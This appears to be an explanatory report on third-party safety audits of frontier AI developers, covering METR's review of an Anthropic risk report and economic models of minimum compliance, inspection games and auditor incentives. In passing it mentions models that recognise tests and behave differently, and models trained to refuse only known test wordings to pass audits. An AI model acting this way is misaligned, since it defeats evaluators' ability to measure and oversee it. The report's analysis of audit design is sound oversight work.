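# Third-Party AI Safety Audits and the Incentive to Do the Minimum

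## Who audits an AI developer, for whom, and what minimum compliance means

A third-party AI safety audit is a check, by a body outside the company, on whether an AI developer builds and runs its systems as safely as it claims or as a standard requires. The most relevant audits here are of frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. These companies know far more about their models than customers, investors or governments do, and much of that knowledge is confidential, so outsiders increasingly rely on auditors to examine the companies on their behalf. As in other industries long before AI, auditors know less than the companies they examine, each extra week of work costs money, and the company often chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors can therefore benefit from examining no more than they must, and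 developers that expect a light check can benefit from preparing only for what it will cover.

### One audit, from request to publication

On 6 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, began an official review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on procedure, which makes the terms of the engagement unusually easy to follow.

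The developer sought the review. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, Anthropic aims to have outsiders comment publicly on its risk reports. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A review becomes compulsory only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for one.

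METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies mostly on donations, but it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has named that access as one reason why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR's staff read the section, an internal Anthropic review of it, some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey. The survey was the main evidence. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the company had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest extra tooling, replace an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that this answer could mean any risk from zero to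 a half. Five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic went back to those five, and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

In its public summary that May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its own conclusion largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science.

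The review is intended for the public and Anthropic's own employees, though the company's executives keep the power to act on its findings. Anthropic read the review first. It could redact sensitive passages under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and it could block publication because the process was still a pilot. It made no redactions and allowed publication. The reviewer depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, yet told the public that the company's argument was not good enough. The arrangement deserves some credit for allowing that criticism, but Anthropic had fairly little to lose from a critic who shared its overall conclusion, and the case doesn't show how the same terms would work for a review that disputed it.

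### Two chains of delegation

Economists analyse arrangements like this one in terms of principals, who delegate a task, and agents, who carry it out with their own interests and information.

In a voluntary audit, the chain of principals and agents starts with the customers, investors and wider public who depend on the developer. They are the principals, and the developer is their agent in building a safe system. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests went badly and how hard managers pushed for the launch date. Its customers know how they plan to use the model and how a failure would harm them, but the developer knows only part of this.

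A developer hires an auditor to win the trust of the people who will read the audit report. This makes the developer the principal and the auditor the agent. The delegation is odd because the developer already knows most of what the auditor has come to find out, and wants the auditor's signature more than the information. The auditor knows how hard it looked and how much doubt it left out of the report, and it may know how the company compares with rivals it has examined. The report's readers are also in effect the auditor's principals, though they have no contract with it. They cannot observe its effort and can seldom read its terms of engagement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than two dozen organisations, notes that developers grant deeper access through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees.

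A legally required audit starts with citizens and their legislature, who delegate the job of making sure developers act safely to a regulator. The regulator knows better than they do what it is able and willing to enforce. It imposes duties on the developer, which knows its own systems far better than any official does. The regulator then leaves the inspection to a private auditor, which makes the regulator the principal and the auditor its agent. Again, only the auditor knows how carefully it looked, though the regulator may know things the auditor does not, such as which lapses it means to punish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act among the laws that require an independent auditor. Three US states have laid the groundwork for the same approach to frontier AI, according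 to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

A law can require an audit and still let the company hire the auditor. The auditor then answers to both a regulator that wants to learn of violations and a client that wants a clean report. Cen and Alur use "third-party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, and call hired outsiders "external". Most writing on frontier AI uses "third-party" for both, as this report does. METR falls somewhere between the two, since it has a confidentiality agreement and free model access but receives no funding from the company.

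Governments could audit AI developers themselves, and public institutes in Britain and the United States do test models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that government auditing can be the main arrangement. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep pace with the companies, and that private auditing spreads power over AI more widely. But they concede that private auditors would be inadequate without public supervision, so they want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

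### Four kinds of check

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that answer different questions.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators give the model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. They might test whether it can write working code to break into a computer system. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make such results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

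An audit of company practices also covers the organisation: who can approve a release, what happens after an incident, how the company uses its computing power, and who can reach the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Brundage and colleagues favour this wider scope because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the whole. A developer keeps many versions of its models at once, so an auditor who examines the well-behaved public version may miss an internal one with broader permissions. A company may also protect its public product well but its weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

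A review of compliance with the developer's own safety framework is narrower. In the framework, the developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. The reviewer takes those commitments as given and checks whether the developer is keeping them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that such reviews can raise compliance and reassure outsiders, but that they also cost money, create information security risks and may harm the developer's reputation.

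A certification body decides whether a product or organisation meets a published standard, and a buyer can rely on its certificate without following the reasoning. Testing laboratories have long done this for consumer goods. METR did not issue Anthropic a certificate. It rated each of the main claims on the quality of the information and the argument, which is more informative for a careful reader but less useful to a buyer in a hurry.

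Organisations define these activities differently. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, both on the basis of deep access to non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats third-party assessment as separate from broader AI auditing and from checks on regulatory compliance. Companies can also employ internal auditors who report directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes. Internal auditors can access more information than external ones, but they are still employees, and their reports are for the board and sometimes for regulators.

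### How deep an audit goes

Two audits of the same kind can differ widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
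| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
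| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose guesses. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The scale runs from finding honest mistakes to ruling out intentional deception, which the two lower levels are less likely to detect. That matters because AAL-1 is roughly where practice stood when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

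They also counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The 2026 review of automated research also looks like AAL-1. For example, METR received summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees and had to take them largely on trust. Several of the proposal's authors work at METR or at other organisations that stand to gain from a larger market for audits. Under the agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators will work inside OpenAI and may see much more.

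### Why looking is expensive

Auditors everywhere check samples, because checking everything would cost too much. Several features of frontier AI make each item in the sample unusually dear.

Much of the evidence is secret, often for good reason. Training methods are trade secrets, weights are a target for theft, and a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon could help someone build one. Auditors therefore need nondisclosure agreements, secure computers or supervised rooms, and the developer's staff must spend time answering their questions. In its early 2026 review of a second sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which took several exchanges to resolve.

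People who can judge the answers are scarce, and the companies under audit also try to hire them. Barnes has written that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Auditors can also lack knowledge outside their own field. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences, but METR did not examine that inference deeply because it lacked the relevant knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity.

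Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use. METR's review took 52 days from its official start to the delivery of its final versions. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that none of the conclusions applied to it. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes systems that evolve faster than the techniques for evaluating them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from such tests.

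Under these pressures, an auditor will drift toward whatever is easy to inspect. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to assess instead of what matters most for risk, often without meaning to.

### Doing the minimum, and when it matters

Suppose a regulator requires every developer to pay for 100 hours of attack testing by skilled hackers before releasing a model, and requires an auditor to confirm that the developer did so. The 100 hours are the floor, the minimum a developer must show to pass.

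Minimum compliance means that a developer meets the required minimum and does nothing more. For example, if the minimum is 100 hours of serious testing, the developer buys exactly 100, even if it could easily have paid for 300.

Now suppose the auditor can count hours but cannot easily judge their quality. Another developer fills its 100 hours with attacks it already knows its model will withstand. The auditor's report is accurate, since the developer did complete the hours. This is proxy compliance, which means the developer meets the requirement the auditor can observe while actual safety stays below the level that would be best for society.

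In a false pass, the auditor reports that the standard was met when it was not. A third developer buys 60 hours, and the auditor reports 100. Whether the developer forged the records, the auditor was careless, or the two colluded, readers get the same false statement. Penalties for untrue reports could discourage some false passes, but not proxy compliance, where nobody has written anything untrue.

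An auditor can also do the minimum. In a perfunctory audit, the auditor reads the total on the summary sheet and signs without opening the logs. If the developer was honest, the report is still correct, so outsiders cannot infer from a correct report that the auditor checked the logs. They can learn that the audit was perfunctory only if the developer fell short and somebody later discovers it.

Minimum compliance can be harmless. If *c(s)* is the cost of reaching a level of safety *s*, and *h(s)* is the harm society should expect at that level, then the socially best level, *s\**, minimizes *c(s)* + *h(s)*. Beyond *s\**, more testing costs more than the harm it would prevent. If the regulator sets the floor at *s\**, and an auditor can and does check every part of it, then a developer that does only the minimum delivers exactly the socially best level.

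Meeting the minimum is therefore enough only if the minimum is set at the right level and auditors can check all of it. Frontier AI has some problems with both. When the minimum is the developer's own safety framework, it tends to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, which limits what an outsider can check. Several companies measure their risks against those of competitors, so their standards could all fall together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Auditors' checks have also been limited, since the audits that companies have allowed so far are mostly at the lower levels of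 the AAL scale.

The two failures need different fixes. If auditors cannot observe what matters, deeper access and more effort will help. If the standard is too low to protect people adequately, a more diligent auditor will only confirm more reliably that developers have met it.

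## Models of the developer: when it pays to stop at the checked minimum

A developer that treats safety rules purely as a cost will compare what it saves by skipping safety work with what it can expect to lose if an auditor finds out. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who analysed crime as a choice that depends on the gain, the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment.

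The auditor in these models is honest and reports whatever it finds. Real auditors may have reasons to look less hard or to soften a report, and those reasons need separate models. But if developers stop at the minimum even when the auditor is honest, making auditors more honest will not be enough to get developers to do more.

### The inspection game

Suppose a developer can save an amount *c* by skipping some required safety work. An inspector, which could be a regulator or an auditor acting for one, audits the developer with probability *p*. An audit of a developer that skipped the work uncovers this with probability *d*, and the developer then pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *p·d·F*, so the developer complies if

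*p·d·F* ≥ *c*.

Let *c* = $2 million, *d* = 0.5 and *F* = $20 million. A developer that is certain it will be audited faces an expected penalty of $10 million, so it complies. If the audit probability is 0.2, the expected penalty falls to $2 million and the developer is indifferent. If the audit probability were fixed, a government could secure compliance just by raising the penalty.

But inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose each audit costs the inspector *k* = 1, and the inspector gains *G* = 10 from each violation it uncovers, perhaps in reputation or in next year's budget. If every developer complied, audits would find nothing and the inspector would do better to stop. Developers would then skip the work, which would make audits worthwhile again. In every outcome, one side would want to switch, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives as the reason the game has no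 equilibrium in which each side does one thing for certain.

The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which each side's behaviour leaves the other side indifferent. If a share *x* of developers violate, an audit brings the inspector *x·d·G* on average and costs *k*. The inspector is indifferent when

*x* = *k*/(*d·G*) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2.

Developers are indifferent when

*p* = *c*/(*d·F*) = 2/(0.5 × 20) = 0.2.

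Out of 100 developers, then, 20 skip the work. The inspector audits 20 of the 100, and on average four of those are violators. It catches two of the four, so 18 of the 20 violators go undetected.

If the penalty doubles to 40, the audit rate that leaves developers indifferent falls to 0.1, but the violation rate stays at 0.2 because *F* does not appear in the formula for *x*. The inspector saves some money by auditing ten developers instead of 20, but catches one violator instead of two, leaving 19 undetected instead of 18.

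*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) makes the general point that each player's equilibrium probability depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. To change what developers do, a government has to change the inspector's payoffs or how much an audit can detect.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate | Undetected violators per 100 developers |
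|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Penalty doubled to 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 19 |
| Saving from violation doubled to 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Audit cost halved to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Inspector's gain doubled to 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Detection doubled to certainty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |

This is a problem for frontier AI, where audits are expensive and the shallower ones are poor at detecting concealment. If *d* fell below 0.1 in this example, auditing a developer known to be in violation would cost 1 and bring in less than 1 on average. The inspector would never audit, and every developer would skip the work. Doubling the penalty would not help, because no one would be auditing.

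An inspector can also lose by challenging a compliant developer. Agarwal and colleagues include such a loss when they apply the same game to AI training, where one model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. In their formula, if detection is certain, each check lowers the checker's payoff by 1 and each catch raises it by 10, the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If the checker loses a further 2 whenever it challenges a good answer, the rate rises to 25%. They also find that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so two sides that adjust gradually may not settle there. Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training, which is far easier than revising a penalty through a legislature.

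The inspection game is a crude model of a real company. It assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise, but few managers decide at random whether to skip a safety test. In an industry with many firms, 0.2 can instead describe the share of firms that violate, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. The game also treats compliance as all or nothing and is played only once. Repeating it does not by itself remove the randomness. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the game ends when it catches a violation, but both sides still randomise in equilibrium.

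### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox arises because the inspector decides case by case whether an audit is worth its cost. Suppose instead that it commits publicly to an audit rate just above 0.2. Every developer then does better by complying, and the inspector keeps spending a little over 0.2 per developer on audits even though they find nothing.

With commitment, a larger penalty is useful again. If *F* doubles to 40, an audit rate just above 0.1 is enough to secure the same compliance at half the cost.

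Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general version of this. In their model, many people make claims to an agency, such as applicants for a US welfare programme who must report assets below $2,000, and the agency commits in advance to how often it will audit each type of claim. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim, that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and that applicants settle on whichever equilibrium hurts the agency most. Even in that equilibrium, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency and social welfare.

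In their model, a false claim that is worth more takes more frequent audits to deter. If the penalty is 40, deterring a false claim worth 10 requires an audit rate of at least 25%, while 10% is enough for a claim worth 4. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor with limited time should most often check the claims that would benefit the developer most if false, such as a claim that a model lacks the dangerous abilities that would delay its release.

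Commitment is hard to sustain because an inspector must keep paying for audits that find nothing, and a finance ministry could easily treat the clean results as a reason to cut the budget. An inspector that gains only from catching violations also has no reason to deter them. In the example above, it would do best to commit to an audit rate just below 0.2. Every developer would then violate, and the inspector would earn about 0.8 per developer, compared with a loss of 0.2 if it deterred them all. So the audit rate has to come from somebody who values compliance itself, such as a legislature that writes the rate into law and funds the audits.

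### Why developers bunch at a pass mark

Safety is usually a matter of degree. A developer can run 10 tests or 50, and fix only the worst weaknesses or most of them. Suppose each unit of safety costs the developer 1, a regulator approves models that reach a safety level of 10, and approval is worth 30 to the developer. Suppose also that the auditor always checks and measures safety exactly.

At a level of 9, the developer has spent 9 and cannot sell its model. At 10 it earns 30 − 10 = 20. At 11 it earns 19, since the extra unit costs 1 and brings in no more revenue, so the developer stops at exactly 10. A developer for which approval is worth only 8 stays out of the market. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove that whenever cost rises with compliance, developers either meet the threshold exactly or do not take part.

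Some developers have their own reasons for being safe, such as demanding customers or the fear of lawsuits. One that would have chosen 14 without any rule stays at 14, while one that would have chosen 6 moves up to the pass mark of 10. An exact pass mark therefore produces a cluster of developers at the mark and leaves none just below it. This raises safety, but the only developers above the mark are those that would have been there without the rule.

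Real safety tests are not exact. Suppose the auditor's score equals the true level plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A developer at exactly 10 now has only a 50% chance of passing. Moving to 11 raises the chance to about 69%, which is worth 5.7 and costs 1. The developer keeps going until another unit would cost as much as it adds. It chooses the level *s* that maximises

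30 × Φ((*s* − 10)/2) − *s*,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here gives the probability of passing. The best choice is about 13.8, with a 97% chance of passing. The developer exceeds the mark by nearly 4 units purely as insurance against an unlucky score.

That result depends on the error being small relative to the value of approval. If the error has a standard deviation of 15, an extra unit of safety never adds more than about 0.8 to the expected reward, which is less than the unit costs. The developer then does better by spending nothing on safety and submitting the model with a 25% chance of passing by luck.

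Retesting also weakens the insurance motive. With the smaller error, a developer at a level of 8 has a 16% chance of passing a single test. If it can take the test five times and submit its best score, the chance rises to 58%, assuming the errors are independent. An auditor who wants noise to encourage caution therefore has to know how many times the developer took the test. How often real firms leave a margin above a legal limit has to be judged from evidence, and other industries have a longer record.

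*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) asks when a regulator with only noisy test results can keep out every non-compliant provider without driving away any compliant one. In its model, providers pay a fee to enter the market and then choose a licence, whose value depends on how well their system scores. The regulator designs the licences so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee with any of them, while a compliant provider can expect to profit from at least one.

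Singh and colleagues prove that such a set of licences exists only if, roughly, any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Even a simple checklist can violate this condition. Suppose a rule limits errors to 10% for each of two groups of users. One model makes errors for 4% of the first group and 14% of the second, and another has the opposite pattern. Both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups, so it passes without improving either model. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model makes errors for 9% of each group. Singh and colleagues assume that providers know their own systems well and care only about expected profit. Their result concerns who enters the market, and does not show that noise makes anyone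 exceed the standard.

### When buyers cannot easily leave

So far the developer has answered only to an inspector. Its customers could also put pressure on it, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models when they will. An AI vendor sells to a business that builds the system into its own work. The vendor chooses the system's auditability, meaning how easily others can examine it, and its mitigation, meaning how much the vendor does to prevent harm. The buyer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it. Finally, harm either occurs or does not, and the regulator can punish the vendor only if there is usable evidence.

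Auditability is the easier of the vendor's two choices. Buyers adopt the system if and only if its auditability reaches a required minimum. Exceeding that minimum costs money, makes it easier to collect evidence against the vendor, and brings no extra sales, so the vendor stops there.

The buyer monitors because evidence of harm gives it some recourse, such as compensation or a credible threat to leave. Switching costs weaken that threat, and with less recourse the buyer monitors less. A business that has built its software and staff training around one vendor's AI may find evidence of a problem but be unable to do much about it. In the model, recourse is divided by one plus the switching cost, so a switching cost of 9 leaves the buyer with a tenth of the recourse it would have if switching were free.

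The vendor then sets its mitigation by comparing the cost with the penalties it would avoid. In the worked example, harm occurs with probability 0.6 − *e*, where *e* is the level of mitigation, and mitigation costs *e*²/2. Evidence emerges with probability

1 − exp(−*t* − *m*),

where *t* is auditability and *m* is the buyer's monitoring. The penalty and the social cost of harm are both set at 1. For society, each extra unit of mitigation prevents harm worth 1 and costs *e*, so it is worth continuing to *e* = 0.60, where no harm is left. But the vendor pays only for harm that comes with evidence. If evidence emerges a fifth of the time, the vendor has roughly a fifth of the incentive it should have.

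| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit capacity | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

In all three settings the vendor's auditability is 0.2, exactly at the floor, so a buyer that looked only at the paperwork could not tell the settings apart. With high lock-in, evidence emerges with probability 0.205. Mitigation is slightly higher, at 0.228 before rounding, because the vendor knows that a buyer facing less harm will monitor less, which gives it a small extra reward for mitigating.

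Burnat and Davidson treat proxy compliance as keeping auditability at the floor and mitigation below the social optimum. They prove that it occurs when there is no independent audit, switching costs are high enough, and the floor is too low to produce adequate evidence without the buyer's help. In the example, the floor alone produces evidence with probability 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18. As switching costs grow without limit, monitoring disappears and mitigation falls toward 0.18.

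Lock-in makes the problem worse, but the low floor on auditability matters more. If the switching cost is set to zero in the same equations, mitigation still reaches only about 0.39. If buyers insisted on auditability of at least 0.92, and the vendor still found the sale worthwhile, the evidence would be strong enough to secure full mitigation without an outside auditor. A documentation requirement can therefore be effective, provided it gives others real power to discover harm.

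Independent audit capacity adds directly to the vendor's exposure, whatever the buyer does. The third setting uses a value of 1, but about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate harm in this example at any level of lock-in. Compulsory incident reports can help similarly if they reach the regulator. Liability for harm does not depend on what the vendor lets others see, so it adds an incentive even where audits are weak.

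Burnat and Davidson's model has a large gap at the point that matters most for auditing, because it treats independent audit capacity as given. Nobody in the model chooses the auditor, pays it or decides how thorough it will be. They acknowledge that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little capacity, and that third-party auditing can become proxy compliance. But when they conclude that strong audits solve the problem, they come close to assuming that such audits exist.

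The result also depends heavily on other assumptions. The buyer can see exactly how much mitigation the vendor has done and lacks only proof, whereas real buyers often have neither the information nor the proof. The buyer does not reward the vendor for exceeding the floor, which guarantees that the vendor won't. There is one vendor and one round, with no reputation to protect, and everyone knows how risky the system is. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The model clearly shows how good paperwork and weak protection can persist together, but not how common this is or how large the gap would be.

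### How a weak floor can lower safety

A low floor can do harm even though developers already above it could carry on as before. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows why this can happen when two companies build a product in sequence. A generalist develops a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own work, at a cost that grows with the square of its effort.

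In the model's simplest case, all costs and revenues are scaled to 1. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The generalist can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must supply the full amount or leave the market. The specialist supplies it and barely breaks even, while the generalist's profit rises to about 0.25. The final product satisfies the regulation with a safety level of 0.49, but the companies would have delivered 0.5 without it.

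A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but a weaker floor reduces safety more. With an equal split, the final product exactly meets any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. A floor just above 0.375 therefore reduces safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by leaving safety to the specialist, so the companies return to a safety level of 0.5.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak floor on the specialist alone backfires, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also show that floors on both companies can avoid the problem. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1.0, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked to agree to this without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep its word once the costs were due.

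The backfiring result depends on customers paying for safety. If they did not, the companies would do nothing without a rule, and even a weak floor would raise safety. The model also assumes that the regulator measures safety perfectly and that nobody evades the rule, so it leaves out the auditor. It still shows that the choice of which company to audit can matter as much as the level of the floor. An auditor could correctly verify that every specialist meets the standard while the upstream companies do less than before.

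### Paying developers to exceed the floor

If developers stop at the minimum because exceeding it isn't worth the cost, a regulator could offer a reward for doing more. Bornstein and colleagues propose offering it through an all-pay auction, in which all bidders pay their bids whether or not they win. A developer's bid is the amount it spends on making its model compliant, which it cannot recover.

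The regulator first rejects any model below the threshold. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. The other developer can still release its model. Since a developer that only meets the threshold will lose the premium to any rival that did slightly more, each has a reason to exceed it.

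How far a developer goes beyond the threshold depends on how much it values the premium. Suppose developers value the premium at anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. Under the auction's bidding formula, a developer that values it at 0.4 will spend 0.2 more than the threshold requires. One that values it at 0.2 will spend only 0.05 more, because it expects to meet rivals that value the premium more. A developer that cares little about the premium will spend barely more than the threshold requires.

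Bornstein and colleagues report that, in numerical simulations, the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a simple pass mark. The simulations draw developers' valuations from assumed distributions and assume that every developer bids optimally. No regulator has tried the scheme on AI companies. The only data from trained models concern the assumption that compliance costs money. In a test with image classifiers, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38 as the share of minority-group images in the training data rose from 5% to 50%. Collecting more of those images would normally cost more.

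The auction also needs a regulator that can reduce compliance to one number and measure it well. The model leaves out the auditor's motives, collusion between developers and who pays for the premiums. A bigger problem is that a prize for the highest score rewards anything that raises the score, including tricks that don't improve safety.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, examine such tricks on platforms that recommend content. An auditor scores what the platform shows to children and sets a limit on the average score. But the same harmful video can appear with different captions or thumbnails, and the auditor's software may give one version a much lower score than another. The platform can then pass by switching to the low-scoring version, without reducing harm. In one of their synthetic tests, everything the platform recommended was harmful, but its average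 score was still within the limit.

Their solution is to give every version of an item the highest score that any equivalent version receives, so that switching between versions gains nothing. When they applied this to the same test at the same limit, harmful recommendations fell to zero. They tested only invented catalogues of content, not real platforms, and assumed that the audit rules stay fixed. An AI developer could try to game an audit in a similar way by training its model to refuse the exact wording of known test questions. The auditor could treat all rephrasings of a question as equivalent, but it would first have to identify them, and a user who finds one the auditor missed may still get a dangerous answer from a model that passed.

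## Models of the auditor: when it pays to look hard and report honestly

The inspector in the inspection game gains from every violation it catches, but an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may lose by catching one. It can avoid that loss by leaving the problem out of its report or by not looking hard enough to find it. A penalty that stops auditors from leaving out problems they have found may not make them look harder.

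### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor has found that a developer falls short of the standard. If it says so, it loses future business worth *R*. If it reports a pass, there is a probability *b* that a second, independent team will check its work, and the auditor then pays a penalty *L*. The expected penalty for the false pass is *b·L*, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly if

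*b·L* ≥ *R*.

If *R* = $3 million and *b* = 0.1, the penalty must be at least $30 million. It can include a fine, damages and the loss of a licence, but an auditor cannot lose more than it has, and a small specialist firm may not have $30 million. If the firm has only $10 million, the back-check rate has to rise to 0.3. The other option is to reduce *R*, for example by making it hard for a developer to dismiss its auditor. A field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both sides of this inequality at once.

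The condition also assumes that the second team finds every shortfall. If it misses half of them, the penalty has to double to $60 million.

### The price of finding out

Before the audit, the auditor doesn't know whether this developer is one of the bad ones. Let *q* be the share of developers that fall short, and suppose that a thorough audit costs the auditor an extra *e* and uncovers a shortfall with probability *d*. An auditor that skips the extra work and passes everyone is exposed to the penalty whenever a developer falls short. Thorough work removes that exposure in a share *q·d* of audits. If uncovering a shortfall cost the auditor no business, the extra work would pay when

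*q·d·b·L* ≥ *e*.

With *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *L* = $30 million, the left side is $300,000. If only 2% of developers fall short, the same penalty justifies just $30,000 of extra work, so an auditor gains less by checking developers as they become safer.

The true condition is stricter, because an auditor that finds a shortfall and reports it also loses *R*. The gain from each discovery is then *b·L* − *R*, and the extra work pays only if

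*q·d·*(*b·L* − *R*) ≥ *e*.

At a penalty of $30 million, the term in brackets is zero, so an auditor who already knows that a developer falls short has just enough reason to report it, but no reason to do the extra work of finding out. To justify $300,000 of extra work, the penalty has to be $60 million when 20% of developers fall short, and $330 million when 2% do.

All of this assumes that the penalty applies whether or not the auditor knew its report was false. If the law punishes only deliberate lies, an auditor is safest if it avoids looking for problems.

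If developers and auditors each choose without seeing what the other has done, some developers fall short and some auditors don't look hard, as in the inspection game. In this example, 20% of developers fall short when the auditor's penalty is $60 million, and 2% when it is $330 million. So a heavier penalty on the auditor reduces violations, whereas a heavier fine on the developer did not.

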